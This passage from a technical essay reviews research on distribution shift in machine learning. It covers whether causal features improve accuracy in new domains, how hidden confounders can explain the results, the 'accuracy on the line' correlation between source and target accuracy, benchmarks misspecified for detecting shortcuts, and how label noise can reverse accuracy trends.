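| Diabetes | White respondents | Other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High income | Other US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | Other US regions | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
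| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | Longer stays | 40 | 39 | 5 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, trying 50 combinations of settings for each. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out source data.

### Results on the 16 tasks

Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the source and the target domain in all 16 tasks, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with the smaller causal sets in every task. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features predicted the most common answer for nearly everyone.

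Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, the shift gap was significantly smaller with all the features. Causal features had the advantage only in predicting death in hospital, where the model predicted survival for almost every patient.

Shift gaps are hard to interpret for models like that one. A model that always predicts "no diabetes" loses 4.7 points in the target domain because diabetes is more common there. Diabetes is also a weak test of the features, since even the best models missed most cases, and the best and worst feature sets were only about a point apart in target accuracy. The differences were much larger for income, voting and public health insurance.

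In all five tasks that had features that were effects of the label, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features raised target accuracy. In the unemployment task, for example, the number of weeks a person worked in the past year is an effect of unemployment, but still helps predict it. On their own, these features were no better than always giving the most common answer in the source domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target domain.

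Only eight tasks had enough source domains to test IRM, risk extrapolation and three other causal methods. None of the five did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. In three tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models trained on a hand-picked set of causal features. The same was true of risk extrapolation in four tasks. The methods may have found similar features, or they may have been weak predictors.

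Algorithms that search for causes did no better. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. Another algorithm, PC, infers causes from patterns of statistical independence. The only cause of diabetes it returned was high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt had classified as an effect.

### Missing and unstable causes

One reply is that the minimax result doesn't cover these causal sets, because it applies to a predictor that uses all the direct causes of the label. For death in hospital, the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, which contain almost no information about why the patient is in intensive care. It would be surprising if they predicted death better than thousands of measurements did.

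The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they leave out fewer causes. Their shift gaps were indistinguishable from those of the full sets in 15 of 16 tasks. But in some tasks the two sets are nearly the same. For sepsis, 39 of 40 features are arguably causal, so the comparison can hardly show whether non-causal features do harm. Income and voting are more informative, since about a third of their features are outside the arguably causal set.

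Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) raise a second problem with the sets in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They examined charts from the original study showing how much each feature's relation to the label changed between source and target. In the three tasks where using only causal features had done worst compared with using all features, many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal had the largest changes. For income, these included race and place of birth. For many non-causal features, the relation had barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or the data lack variables that affect both the features and the label.

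These charts are more useful for explaining the results than for choosing features, because measuring the change requires labelled data from the target domain. They also treat each feature separately, while the theorem is about all the causes together. As in the earlier example of smoking and age, one cause's relation to the label can change between domains even if the full set's relation doesn't.

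The clearest example of an unstable cause comes from ASSISTments, an online learning tool. Models predict whether a student will solve a problem on the first attempt, with about 700 schools as sources and 10 others as the target. Removing the feature that records which skill the problem tests, such as rounding, made models more accurate at the new schools. The skill clearly affects success, but the mix of skills differed greatly between the source and target schools. Nastl and Hardt have no full explanation for the result.

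They found this exception by testing 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks. No subset did significantly better than the full set in any other task. The search would probably detect one very harmful feature, because many random subsets leave it out. But it could easily miss a particular good combination, since the income task's 23 features alone form more than eight million subsets.

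### Shifts that may be too mild

Causal features protect against large changes in the other features, so they may have no advantage if the changes are small. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which x is a cause of the label and r is a set of non-causal features:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

They train with s = 1. Setting s = −1 in the target reverses the relation between r and the label, and the model that uses only x then does better.

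The equation also shows how large the change has to be. If x and r are independent and both b·r and the noise have variance 1, the mean squared errors are:

| s in the target | Model with all features | Model with x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Leaving out the non-causal features improves accuracy only if they lose more than half their effect. Nastl and Hardt found a similar result in their own simulations, where they shifted the features, the label or the hidden causes by varying amounts. Causal features predicted better only when the shift was strong and confined to the effects of the label.

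The shifts in several of the real tasks look mild. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) found that a tuned neural network was only 1.2 to 4.4 points less accurate in the target than in the source on five of them. By comparison, ERM's accuracy fell by 70 points on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reversed.

However, mild shifts can't explain every result. In the ASSISTments task, some models lost more than 25 points at the new schools, and the most harmful feature there was a causal one.

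Nastl and Hardt suggest a related explanation, that the domains may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. The best classifier for one domain is then also the best for the others, and a flexible model with all the features can come close to it. This is true if the proportions depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the label, as when the same opacity called for different diagnoses at two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia.

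### Hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues offer an explanation for both the success of ERM and the value of non-causal features. A *hidden confounder* is a variable that is missing from the data but influences both the features and the label. In a task about which families receive food stamps, for example, the local economy could affect both a family's circumstances and its need for help. The argument has three steps:

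1. The label depends on the features X and the hidden confounder U, and this relation, P(Y | X, U), is the same in every domain.
2. A model that sees only X has to average over the possible values of U. As Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, also point out, this gives P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, u) × P(u | X).
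3. If U is more common in one domain than in another, P(u | X) changes, and so does P(Y | X). The causal features are then an unstable guide to the label, although the underlying relation is the same.

A non-causal feature can help by carrying information about U. Suppose smoking and poverty both raise the risk of pneumonia, but the hospital records only smoking. Among smokers, 60% of those who are poor have pneumonia and 20% of the others. Smokers are more often poor at hospital D than at A. The records also show who has public insurance, which has no effect on pneumonia but covers 90% of poor smokers and 10% of the others at both hospitals. These invented numbers give:

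| | Hospital A | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who are poor | 50% | 80% |
| Pneumonia among all smokers | 40% | 52% |
| Pneumonia among smokers with public insurance | 56% | 59% |
| Pneumonia among smokers without it | 24% | 32% |

A classifier trained at A on smoking alone predicts "no pneumonia" for every smoker, which is correct for 60% of smokers at A and 48% at D. If it also uses insurance, it predicts "pneumonia" for smokers with public insurance, and its accuracy across all smokers is 66% at A and 61% at D. The non-causal feature raises accuracy at both hospitals and narrows the shift gap from 12 points to 5, much as in Nastl and Hardt's results. But it helps only because insurance is related to poverty in the same way at both hospitals. If most people with public insurance at D were well off, using insurance would lead to wrong predictions there.

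Reddy and colleagues demonstrate the effect with simulated data. In one example, the label rose with the observed feature within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data found the opposite trend. IRM, risk extrapolation and Group DRO made similar mistakes. Adding each domain's summary statistics, such as the mean of the feature, recovered the right direction, and adding a feature related to the hidden confounder reduced the error further. In another simulation, the error fell as they increased the number of such features from 0 to 20. Computing the summary statistics requires unlabelled data from the target domain, so using them is domain adaptation.

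Some of Nastl and Hardt's results fit this account. Models predicted high blood pressure less well in the target domain when the state where a person lives was removed, and Nastl and Hardt suggest that the state carries information about social and economic conditions. Removing the hospital also made predictions of sepsis worse, perhaps because hospitals serve patients with different risks. But the domains in the sepsis task are short and long stays in intensive care rather than different hospitals. When the target is a new hospital, a model that relies on hospital identity can fail, as the pooled X-ray models did.

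The accuracies that Reddy and colleagues report for real data give the account only limited support. These are averages over several TableShift tasks, all measured in the target domain:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network (ERM) | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
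| Risk extrapolation (V-REx) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For XGBoost, moving from causal to arguably causal features raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding the remaining features raised it by only 0.3. For three of the five methods, the remaining features slightly lowered accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from features that may well be causes, which fits the simpler explanation that the causal sets had left out some causes.

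The low scores for IRM and risk extrapolation are also hard to interpret, because the averages are taken over five random choices of settings. After tuning on five tasks, IRM still averaged 65.5%, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network. Part of this gap comes from the diabetes task, where IRM averaged 43.5% with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs, so some runs must have failed badly. Nastl and Hardt had excluded that task from their tests of IRM because it lacked two adequate source domains.

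There is little direct evidence that hidden confounders changed in these datasets. Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift, but these could have other causes, and some of the measurements can't be right. For seven of eight datasets, they report that the domain carries about two bits of information about the label once the features are known, but a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list possible confounders. Its suggestions, such as state policies and local economic conditions, are plausible but don't show that these confounders changed.

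They also claim to prove that, under hidden confounding, a model should learn relations specific to each domain. The proof assumes both that the information the domain gives about the label doesn't shrink once the features are known and that it doesn't grow, so it must stay exactly the same. That fails, for instance, when disease rates differ between hospitals and an X-ray reveals which hospital it came from, because the hospital's name then adds no information about the disease beyond what the image gives. The three-step argument doesn't depend on this proof.

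### A dataset where causal features would win

None of these researchers dispute the minimax theorem, but they disagree about how often its assumptions hold in practice. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings don't contradict the theorem, and their critics agree that its assumptions probably fail in these tables. Nastl and Hardt doubt that the assumptions often hold, partly because causal effects can vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California.

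To show causal features performing best, a dataset would need to record the important direct causes accurately, and those causes would have to affect the label in the same way in the target. It would also need other features that predict well in the sources but whose relation to the label weakens greatly or reverses in the target. Researchers would have to choose the causal features before seeing any target results and have enough target labels to measure the difference.

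Nastl and Hardt suggest two candidates. The first is a set of records from 78 US hospitals. Researchers used it in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that those at low risk could stay at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment helped them. They would not get that treatment at home, so the relation could easily reverse. But the records cover only patients treated in hospital, so they can't be used to test which model would do best for patients at home.

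The second candidate is MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from a hospital that changed its computer system in 2008. Models trained on the raw data from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change, while models that used broader clinical categories chosen by experts stayed fairly accurate. But these categories mainly group different records of the same measurement, so they would protect a model from a change in how the hospital records heart rate even if heart rate is only a sign that the patient is dying and not a cause of death.

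## Correlation between source and target accuracy across models

In all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the features that gave the highest accuracy in the source domain also did so in the target. Other researchers have looked for a similar correlation between source and target accuracy across hundreds or thousands of models. If models that do better at hospitals A, B and C also do better at D, an engineer can choose a model for D without any data from D.

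### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, named the pattern. Their design has three steps:

1. Train many models on the same source data, varying the type of model, its settings, the training time and the amount of data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on new source data and on target data.
3. Plot one point per model, with source accuracy on the horizontal axis and target accuracy on the vertical axis.

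Researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line, especially after they rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7, a model with 84% source accuracy has 76% target accuracy, and one with 97.7% has 92%.

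The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a close imitation of the original | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a close imitation of the original | 219 | 0.996 |
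| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | The worst region in 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photos, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photos, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The clearest exception to this correlation was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides. Models with 95% accuracy at the source hospitals had between 50% and 95% accuracy at the unseen one, and averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the spread. The correlation was also weak (R² = 0.44) when Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

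They offer a simple model of why a line appears. A linear classifier has weights θ, and each class has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the class averages by α and the noise by γ, and it also moves the averages a distance β in some direction Δ, opposite ways for the two classes. It follows that:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β/γσ)·cos(θ, Δ)

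If the direction is random and there are 10,000 features, the cosine is typically about 0.01, so every model lies close to a line with slope α/γ. But a shortcut that reverses moves the class averages directly against features that the models have learned to use. The direction is then not random, so the last term can be large and can differ from model to model.

### Why the pattern counted against shortcuts

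If models often relied on shortcuts that fail in the target, some of the best models on source data would be among the worst on target data, and the points would scatter or slope downwards. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that people have often taken the upward lines as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. ERM's strong results in the tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz seemed to support this. An engineer could conclude that the best way to prepare for hospital D is to train a better ordinary model on data from A, B and C.

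Miller and colleagues argue against working only on source accuracy, because some shifts have no linear trend and better pretraining can sometimes raise a model's target accuracy above the trend line. Their choice of datasets also limits what can be concluded from their results. Six of the ten pairs in their summary use CIFAR-10 as the source, and several targets were deliberately built to imitate the source, so there is little reason to expect a shortcut feature's correlation with the label to reverse in them.

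### When a benchmark can reveal a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the lines reflect the choice of benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by three of them, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states a condition of this kind more plainly. The shortcut's relation to the label must reverse in the target, or become weak enough relative to the noise.

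A small example shows what "weak enough" means. Suppose an opacity and a scanner mark each average +1 for patients with pneumonia and −1 for the others, with independent noise of variance 1. Three classifiers give the mark no weight, half as much weight as the opacity, or equal weight. The opacity is equally informative everywhere, but the mark changes in the target:

| Weight on the mark | Source | Target, mark at 80% strength | Target, mark uninformative | Target, mark reversed |
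|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Half | 91% | 89% | 81% | 67% |
| Equal | 92% | 90% | 76% | 50% |

On the first of the three targets, the classifiers that rely most on the shortcut are still the most accurate. A benchmark built on that target would rank them highest, even though they would fail if the mark's correlation with the label reversed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such benchmarks misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts.

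Koyejo, one of the researchers, gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A model learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Testing the model at a second hospital will not expose this problem if most patients with a collapsed lung there already have tubes too, but testing it on patients who have not yet been treated would.

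Colored MNIST passes the test when the target is the domain with reversed colours. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they audited, including many of the image collections in DomainBed and WILDS, fail because they still show accuracy on the line, a strong correlation between source and target accuracy across models. They suggest looking for natural events that disrupt a correlation, such as a pandemic.

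A benchmark is not necessarily suitable just because its models don't fall on a line. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10, for example, weakens the trend without planting a shortcut. Whether a line appears can also depend on the models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 944 models on Camelyon17 and found a correlation of 0.99 between source accuracy and accuracy at one of the unseen hospitals, where Miller and colleagues had found no precise trend. A few very poor models can produce a correlation that high even if the good ones vary a lot. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, was 0.81.

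### An average that hides a reversal

A benchmark can also show a line because it mixes patients for whom the trend runs in opposite directions. In this invented example, 80% of the target patients follow the usual trend and 20% follow the reverse:

| Model | Source | Larger group (80%) | Smaller group (20%) | All target patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 85% | 76% | 50% | 70.8% |
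| 3 | 90% | 82% | 40% | 73.6% |

Out of 1,000 target patients, model 3 is correct for 736 and model 1 for 680. Among the 200 patients in the smaller group, however, model 3 is correct for only 80 and model 1 for 120. Because the larger group has four times as many patients, the overall trend would turn downwards only if accuracy in the smaller group fell more than four times as fast as it rose in the larger one.

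If the hospital knew what set the smaller group apart, it could plot the two groups separately. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues designed a method, OODSelect, to look for such groups without that information:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source domains, and measure each model's source accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each target example correctly.
3. Fix a number S, and search for the S target examples on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with source accuracy.

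There are far too many subsets to try them all. The method therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent:

minimise over s: corr(source accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ·(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. These are the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

| Target | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
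|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from MIMIC | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photos from LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four other collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. Across all the MIMIC images, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.85. On a selected subset of 30,000 images the correlation was −0.99, while on random subsets of the same size it stayed at 0.85. But correlation doesn't measure how steep the trend is, so at −0.99, target accuracy could fall by 20 points or by half a point between the models with the lowest and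 highest source accuracy.

### Whether the search creates the effect

A search through 71,433 images could easily find a negative correlation by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by using 60% of the models to select images, 20% to choose among the selections and 20% to measure the final correlation. On the chest X-rays, the reversal also persisted when the selection and test models came from different architecture families, though its strength changed. The small subset in PACS shows that the search doesn't always find a large reversal.

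These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of the particular models. But the search had access to every target image, so the results don't show that the next 70,000 patients would include a similar group. A stronger test would describe the subset using half the images, then check whether the trend also reverses for images in the other half that fit the description.

Finding such a description was difficult. In Terra Incognita, the selected photos included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the others were more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the picture in daylight. The researchers had AI models describe the selected images, but the results were inconsistent. One description of the VLCS photographs was "x-ray or radiographic".

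For the chest X-rays, the selected patients differed significantly from the rest in sex, race, medical devices and a category of pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs). The paper reports the pleural category in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. It also reports that 39% of the selected images had no finding. The 68% and 39% can't both be right if they are shares of the same images, because they add up to more than 100%.

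A reversed trend can come from the labels rather than a shortcut. If an X-ray showing pneumonia is labelled "healthy", a good model gets it "wrong" more often than a poor one. A set of mislabelled images would therefore show a reversed trend on held-out models too, as would borderline images that MIMIC labels differently from the source hospitals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested the images that models misclassified most often and usually found a correlation near zero, which they take as evidence that the method isn't just picking out difficult or mislabelled images. But accuracy varies little across models on images that almost all of them get wrong, so this test can't rule out mislabelled images that only the better models get "wrong".

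The researchers also measured the accuracy of vision-language models that had not been trained on the source domains, using the same selected subsets. Source and target accuracy were now positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue slides. Wrong labels should lower a good model's measured accuracy however it was trained, so mislabelling alone would not easily explain the change. The researchers warn against concluding that these models are robust, because their pretraining data may have included both the source and target images, or neither.

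### How label noise can reverse the trend

Wrong labels in the training data can change the correlation between source and target accuracy from positive to negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Models with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy when there was little label noise, but lower target accuracy when there was a lot.

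A second experiment used satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut for the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks, with these results:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Trend across models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Perfect | Negative |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Imperfect, for instance because training stopped early | Positive but weaker |

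The shortcut alone did not reverse the trend, since the networks trained on clean labels also had the shortcut. The explanation involves *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "pneumonia". To fit this label, a network has to use something other than the opacity, such as the exact brightness of a corner. Each memorised error can add weight to such features, which do little harm at the source hospitals but can do a lot at a hospital where they change.

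Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. They assume that the shift does not change the relevant features and, on average, moves the nuisance features against the classifier's weights. Suppose a patient with pneumonia has a score of +3, where any positive score means pneumonia, and each nuisance feature has a weight of 0.1 and shifts by −1 on average. With 20 such features, the score falls by an average of 2, to +1, and the diagnosis is usually still right. With 50, it falls by an average of 5, to −2. If the shifts vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the theorem implies that the chance of a wrong diagnosis with 50 features is at least 98%.

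In simulations with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features, a larger training set always raised source accuracy. It also raised target accuracy when all the labels were correct, but lowered it when some were wrong, because the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them more weight. The relationship between source and target accuracy was most strongly negative when the shift directly opposed the classifier's weights, and became positive as the angle between the two approached 90 degrees.

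A noise level of 0.5 is extreme, and stopping training early was enough to restore a positive trend, so these experiments don't show that reversals are common. Still, an engineer with noisy labels should be wary of choosing the network with the highest source accuracy when all the candidates have memorised their training labels.

### Judging a single training method

Even a perfect line is compatible with a shortcut that harms every model on it. Return to the opacity and the scanner mark, and suppose that every model gives the mark half as much weight as the opacity, while the mark reverses in the target. The models differ only in how clearly they detect the opacity:

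| Strength of the opacity signal | Source | Target | Target without using the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 67% | 84% |
| 2 | 99% | 91% | 98% |

On the probit scale, models with different signal strengths fall exactly on a line with a slope of 1, yet each would do better in the target if it ignored the mark. A line is therefore evidence against harmful shortcuts only if the models differ in how much they rely on such shortcuts. If all the models come from ordinary training, their correlation can't show how well IRM or another invariance method would have performed.

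Researchers sometimes judge a new method by whether its models lie above ERM's line, meaning that their target accuracy is higher than their source accuracy would predict. This can also mislead, because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a model can get above the line by guessing at random on some of its inputs. On the earlier line with a slope of 0.7, a two-class model with 97.7% accuracy in the source has 92% in the target. If it replaces half its answers with coin flips, its accuracies fall to 74% and 71%. The line predicts only 67% in the target at 74% in the source, so the new model is 4 points above the line but 21 points less accurate at hospital D than the original.
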